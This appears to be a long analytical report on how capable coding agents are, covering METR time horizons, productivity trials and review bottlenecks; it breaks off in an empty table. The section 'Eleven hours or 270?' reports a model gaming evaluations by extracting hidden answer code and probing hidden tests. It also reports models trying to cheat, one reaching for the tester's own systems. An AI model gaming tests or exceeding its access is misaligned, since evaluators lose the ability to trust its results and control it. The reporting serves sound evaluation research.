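Newer benchmarks try to score code quality directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark where maintainers wrote a checklist for each task, and a patch that fails any essential item gets zero. Snorkel AI (2026) reports two scores on its Senior SWE-Bench. The basic score counts solutions that pass the tests, while the "tasteful" score also considers whether the code avoids bloat and follows the project's practices. In July 2026, Opus 5 had a basic score of 62.1%, up from about 44% for Opus 4.8. This is a large gain in working code within one model generation,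 but the basic score doesn't measure whether code quality also improved.

### When agents build on their own code

Poor code causes most of its problems later, when somebody has to change it again. Jin and colleagues describe two ways in which agents' earlier patches caused later failures in ChainSWE. In the amaranth project, the developers' fix changed four files, but an agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers changed five files, but an agent changed only the two that the issue named. When the agent later made a correct edit elsewhere, a test failed because the other three files were out of date.

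A test suite that checks one issue at a time would miss both mistakes. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average success rate, which was 36.9% with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it. The agents may have needed a better sense of how much to change more than a better memory.

All seven models did worse when building on their own code, and stronger models did not always write code that was easier to build on. Opus 4.7 lost 39% of its success rate on average, slightly more than the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which lost 36%.

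Cuadron and Gupta got more encouraging results with newer models. The agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code unless an earlier mistake had gone unnoticed. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't prove that newer models write better code, but it suggests that undetected bugs are now a bigger problem than messy design, at least across a series of 20 requests.

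## Are the tasks that agents can finish still getting longer?

A benchmark score must level off as it nears 100%, even if models keep improving. METR's time horizon has no upper limit because it measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. But the estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, and they mostly describe well-defined tasks that software can score. For tasks that require judgement, there is too little data to show a trend.

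### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing code for a graphics chip to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

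METR first had people do most of the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the time instead.

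Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the logarithm of the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other fitted number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β.

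METR's original horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, as given in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (289/27)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for Opus 4.5 |
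|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With a horizon of nearly five hours, the model would still fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, and it could complete some tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon is based on the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much faster.

### From minutes to hours

METR re-estimated many of its horizons in January 2026 with a larger suite of 228 tasks. The first five rows of the table come from that update and predate the March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

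| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
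| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | very noisy |

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's warning that measurements are noisy at Mythos Preview's level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR delays or skips some models because its capacity is limited, so a missing model is not evidence that progress has stalled.

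Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. On the larger suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold at the slowest of these rates, 6.9-fold at the middle rate and 17-fold at the fastest.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Ord's argument about one-off gains leads to the same prediction.

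Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain part of the long-run growth. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 cases compared with 8 for GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks. If errors piled up at a fixed rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, better recovery could not have lengthened the tasks that agents can finish.

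### When would agents do a month's work?

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, which is about 5.4 doublings short of a month. Counting from April 2026, each of the three growth rates gives a different date:

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
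|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 131 days | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 207 days | early 2028 | spring 2029 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that agents would reach 50% success between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer dates are earlier because the horizon grew faster than the long-run trend.

All of these dates assume that the growth rate stays constant and that the starting point is right. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were only eight hours, each date would be one doubling (three to seven months) later. A change in the growth rate would matter much more. The dates also assume that month-long tasks differ from shorter ones only in length, which is doubtful because people rarely spend a month on a job with fixed instructions and an automatic score.

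The length of a task also depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours, or a working month, would take a maintainer about 9 to 33 hours, so an agent with a one-month horizon might do only one to four days' work for a team that knows its code well. The set of issues was small, but this gap probably helps explain why Naam's estimates for real work at Google and OpenAI are in minutes rather than hours.

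### How uncertain are the horizons?

Few tasks in METR's older suite are useful for distinguishing between the strongest models. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes and 94% of the tasks that take them between 16 minutes and about an hour. Results on the shortest tasks therefore add almost nothing to the estimate of the model's time horizon. The post recommends adding tasks that would take people between 16 hours and five days.

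Cotra notes that, of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. A few more successes or failures on such tasks could change the model's measured time horizon a lot. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR accepted the need for harder tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) argued for much longer ones.

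The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. METR also bases a task's length only on successful attempts. People who failed might have needed longer, so this can make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these problems in mind. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

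METR may have underestimated how fast horizons have grown, because it may have given its harder tasks to its better programmers. An average programmer would then take longer on the long tasks than METR's times suggest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR assigned tasks this way.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that METR relied on contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of its own peers. The sample was unusual, since most of the people in it had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The horizons are therefore an uncertain guide to how agents compare with the engineers at a particular company. The effect on the trend is probably smaller, for the reason ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests.

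The complaint about tasks is more serious. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and none involves working with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake, whereas an engineer who deletes a production database can't just try again.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether such differences hide a plateau. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. This is good evidence that messiness alone had not stopped progress by early 2025, but it isn't conclusive, because even the messiest task in the suite was scored automatically.

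Automatic scoring also makes a task easy to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools. The paper suggests that recent training had not focused on that setup, though there was too little data from before reasoning models to be sure. METR's horizons could therefore be rising faster than general ability, even if no developer trained on METR's tasks.

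### Eleven hours or 270?

In June 2026, METR produced three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes how the model extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer and used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% horizon |
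|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out could inflate the result if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes rewards the wrong ability. METR said it did "not consider any of these numbers" to be a robust measurement.

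The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, or 4.6 doublings, which equals 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's recent growth rates. The treatment of cheating could therefore make the same model look like a setback or a huge leap, and it matters more than most of the statistical choices critics have examined.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Careful review can catch some of this cheating, but longer tasks leave more to review.

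### Longer tasks and judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update to its evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

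The longer tasks are especially useful for testing whether agents have a ceiling. The original suite's tasks went up to about 30 hours, so its results could not have shown whether agents were incapable of any task over 100 hours.

METR also tried tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble the parts of software engineering that have no test suite, such as reviewing a proposed design, where an engineer has to decide whether the reasoning is sound and whether the result would be worth having.

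But the models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. According to the same report, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a design might clear METR's bar and still not be useful to its staff. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, though, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

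Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap between carrying out research and producing results that experts accept. They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to show how often this happens, but they do show why a long horizon on programming tasks might not carry over to a project in which deciding what to build is the hard part.

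### Epoch's index as a second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It also doesn't require timing people on the tasks, which avoids one of the biggest problems with METR's horizons.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. That is almost exactly METR's doubling time for models since 2023. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule came from models that METR had already measured, and both measures favour tasks that are easy to check.

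The index is more informative about models too strong for METR's older suite, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without timing anyone. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the old relationship between index points and hours still holds, which only direct tests on long tasks can confirm.

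Anthropic's version also shows that one company's trend can differ from the industry's. METR used this index to estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Naam attributes much of the speed-up to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

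Equal steps on either measure don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this undermines both the claim that AI is improving exponentially and the claim that it has hit a wall. On METR's chart, going from one hour to two looks the same as going from 16 to 32. If METR plotted hours instead of doublings, progress before 2025 would look almost flat and the rise since then would look explosive. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more informative to check whether new models can do tasks that all earlier ones failed.

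### What would a ceiling look like?

If agents could never complete tasks that take people more than 40 hours, new models would keep getting better at shorter tasks while their success on longer ones stayed near zero. The 80% horizon would then catch up with the 50% horizon, and both would stop growing before they reached 40 hours. By Naam's figure, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, roughly the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. The two horizons had therefore grown by about the same factor, though the noise in Mythos Preview's results makes this comparison rough.

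A suite that had run out of hard tasks would also produce a flat line. In that case, models would pass most of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval would rise sharply. Opus 4.6's results looked like this. To distinguish a ceiling on ability from a shortage of hard tasks, METR needs sound tasks that are well beyond current models, and people who can finish them.

If there were a general ceiling, new models from several companies would gain much less than 14 points a year on Epoch's index while the hardest benchmarks remained mostly unsolved. A slowdown at one company would be much weaker evidence, since OpenAI's pretraining appeared to stall for years and then recovered.

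A ceiling on judgement alone might not appear on either chart, because both mainly cover tasks that a program can score. Agents could go from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones while the evaluations they designed stayed at "borderline above the bar". To detect that, METR would have to repeat its judgement tasks over several generations of models, with reviewers who don't know which model produced each design.

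## What happens when software teams use coding agents?

Software teams that adopt coding agents write far more code, but studies so far have found a much smaller increase in finished software. Much of the extra code waits for people to review it. Companies may not have adapted yet, or agents' code may be too unreliable to use without checking. Existing data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

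### A trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI tools save experienced programmers time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real issues they planned to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 issues. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

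The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact, issues took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

The developers chose the issues before the coin flip, so AI couldn't distort the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier company experiments counted finished work instead. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of these experiments, with 4,867 developers in total. Access to an autocomplete tool, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

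The two results don't necessarily conflict. The developers in METR's study worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. They knew the code very well, which left AI less time to save, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might still help in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same developers.

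### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero, with confidence intervals from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones. The estimate for the original developers went from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% speed-up in the second, though *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes it as essentially unchanged.

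METR considers its new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine one-hour issues, and AI saves three minutes on each, plus one 20-hour issue that takes only two hours with AI. AI cuts the total time by 64%, but if the developer leaves out the long issue, the measured saving would be only 5%.

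METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some participants worked on another task while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and got a speed-up of about 20%, with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

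### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

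AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. But productive developers also use AI more, so AI may not have caused all of the later gain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

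The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of this measures how useful the new code was, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's early result on mature projects. The difference could arise because agents struggle with large, unfamiliar codebases, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may have made them easier to work on.

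He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, so other firms would probably benefit less. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### From lines of code to releases

The number of pull requests is a poor measure of how much software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several stages of production. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the estimates for developers who used autocomplete, agents they supervised and agents that worked on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.

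| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers chose to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI, and found very small effects. But the main data cover only public projects, so they leave out most company software. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a team that releases monthly could put twice as much into each update without changing the count.

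Another study partly addresses that last problem. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. Like the previous study, theirs found much more code and little more finished software. Companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after agents arrived, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and major features did not change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks.

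A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a modest gain. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work and calls Chen and Stratton its "collaborators". Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) notes that many of the companies had also adopted agents recently and were still working out how to use them.

### Why the extra code gets stuck

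Review is the clearest bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
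| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In Chen and Stratton's data, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often and wrote 35% more comments per pull request. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some reviews, but people still wrote more than three-quarters of the comments.

Surveys and data from companies that sell developer tools also suggest that review has become the bottleneck, but these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. GitLab, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, surveyed 1,528 people in the field. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that 85% agreed AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros, which sells engineering analytics, as reporting that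 review time, bugs and incidents have grown several times faster than individual developers' output.

Even with faster reviews, changes would still have to work together, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of changes. Ten changes in progress form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs won't conflict, but a person or a tool has to find the ones that do. Output also depends on how quickly people decide what to build. If a company settles on five new features a month, it will get only those five, even if agents finish them in a week.

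Demand can be a limit too. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome extension store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. People also have limited time for new apps, so even perfect engineers might not have increased total use by much.

Demirer and colleagues use a simple model to show how a later stage can limit the benefits of faster coding. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with further work, such as reviewing it. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the amount of further work stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

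[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the share of a small increase that passes through to the next stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of further work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

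In the model, the cap depends on people continuing to do the later work, and it disappears if AI can do that work without human review. The estimate of σ comes from tools that mostly wrote code and pull requests, so it describes how people used AI up to early 2026, not what a future agent could do.

### Decide, execute, deliver

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better models alone won't remove the bottlenecks. They compare software work to a sandwich in which people decide what to build, a person or an AI carries out the plan, and people deliver the result, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they think the outer two will be hard to automate because they depend on a deep human understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings.

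A 2019 review of earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end could do about 10% more work, and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much. The productivity gain from faster coding therefore depends heavily on the job.

They also point out that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that growth is about three percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, they found other likely causes, such as financial pressure at the payments company Block. This is good evidence against the claim that agents had already replaced engineers on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of what agents can do, because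 cheaper software could increase demand for engineers even as agents take over more of each project.

The best reply is that the boundary between the layers can move. Checking code belongs to the "deliver" layer, yet the company that He and colleagues studied handed much of it to AI in less than a year. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology start-up, cites GitHub's September 2026 announcement that its Copilot agent can approve pull requests, and a paper in which Monperrus argues that agents are superseding human code review. Deciding may shift similarly. A company can let an agent choose a database or propose the next feature, and an agent could interview users about what they want.

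Handing over a task doesn't prove that the agent does it well, though, and models were poor reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Companies may also be cutting back on review because they are too busy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors it calls "fleet operators", down from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

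People would still do some of the work in the outer layers even if agents were perfect. A hospital has to decide what it wants from its record system, and it may want a person to answer for failures. But it would have to decide what it wants even if it hired human engineers, and whether a person should answer for failures depends partly on law and trust. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that engineers' jobs won't disappear as soon as AI can write all the code. They give less reason to think that agents could never learn to check a design or work out what a customer needs.

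### Is the bottleneck in the company or the model?

A queue for review doesn't by itself show that agents are bad at programming, because companies review people's code too. In the same open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. A company that hired a hundred excellent engineers but no more reviewers would also get a queue.

But the need for review may come from a limit in the model. If agents kept making serious mistakes that they couldn't detect, people would have to keep checking their work, however well the company was organised. To judge this, we would need to know whether agents' code needs more checking than an engineer's code for the same job, and whether newer models reduce the difference.

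The evidence on how coding agents affect code quality is mixed. Reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data asked for changes much more often after agents arrived, and project maintainers told METR they would reject many patches that passed the tests. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. But these pull requests did not go through more rounds of changes, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, although mistakes could also have gone unnoticed so far.

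A blind comparison would be more informative. Engineers and agents would do the same tasks, and reviewers would look for serious faults in the code without knowing who wrote it. If the agents' code had no more faults than the engineers' but the company still checked it more heavily, the delay from the extra checking would come from the company's habits. A limit in the network would become a more plausible explanation if the agents' code had more faults and the gap persisted through several generations of models and different training methods.

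Companies could also let a random selection of low-risk changes skip human review, then compare outages, security problems and repair costs over the next year with those from low-risk changes that were reviewed. If human review cut the rate of serious faults from 2% to 1%, about 2,300 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could probably collect enough changes quickly, but the faults would take longer to appear.

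A company could test whether review is what delays releases by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If those teams released no more software than the others, the delay would probably have another cause, such as the time spent deciding what to build.

Companies would also need to record which model wrote each change. He and colleagues tried to measure whether output jumped when Anthropic released new models, but their records didn't show which model each developer was using. A made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of the general growth in AI use.

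## What do AI companies' records of their own work show?

AI companies have far more data on how their staff use agents than outside researchers do. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published some of this data. Agents are finishing more of the long tasks that staff give them, but they still fail often enough on short ones to need supervision. The companies are mostly measuring their own products, and outsiders can check very little of what they publish.

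### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's November 2026 figures cover research and development tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate doubled to 46% on tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours and rose to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task times, whereas METR scores its benchmark attempts with a program and mostly uses measured times.

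Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The second and fourth rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
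| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for users, so agents did worst at the work most like ordinary software engineering. Serving tasks may also take longer than monitoring tasks, which would explain some of the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI counted some of that work as successful, its rates are too high.

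OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This matters more when success rates differ this much between types of task, because a change in the mix can raise the overall rate even if agents get no better at any of them. For example, if agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, their overall success rate is 36% when a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and 57% when three-fifths are.

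Researchers' growing use of agents could also have lowered the rate. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone running four agents can try one on a task that will probably fail while the others keep working, and such attempts lower the average.

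Agents had a smaller role in deciding what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity from January to August into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew across these phases, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

By November this had begun to change in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of the ideas for the later GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

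### Nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that agents are far less capable at real work than benchmark trends imply. He estimates that agents at OpenAI complete tasks about 16 minutes long 80% of the time. For Google, the equivalent task length is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

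For comparison, Naam predicts benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He predicts about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real-work horizon, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real-work horizon. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

Naam acknowledges that METR had expected some of this gap, because its task lengths are based on newcomers and an expert in the area might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates are for people who know its systems well, the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between METR's contractors and maintainers would by itself reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly two- to seven-fold.

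Familiarity with the code can't easily explain why the gap is growing, though. If experts are always ten times as fast, every horizon changes by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same.

### Why the 80% horizon stayed short

A rough calculation shows how success on long tasks can double while the 80% horizon barely moves. It draws METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success. In October it cut them by only 37%. Extending the curves to shorter tasks gives these horizons:

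| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
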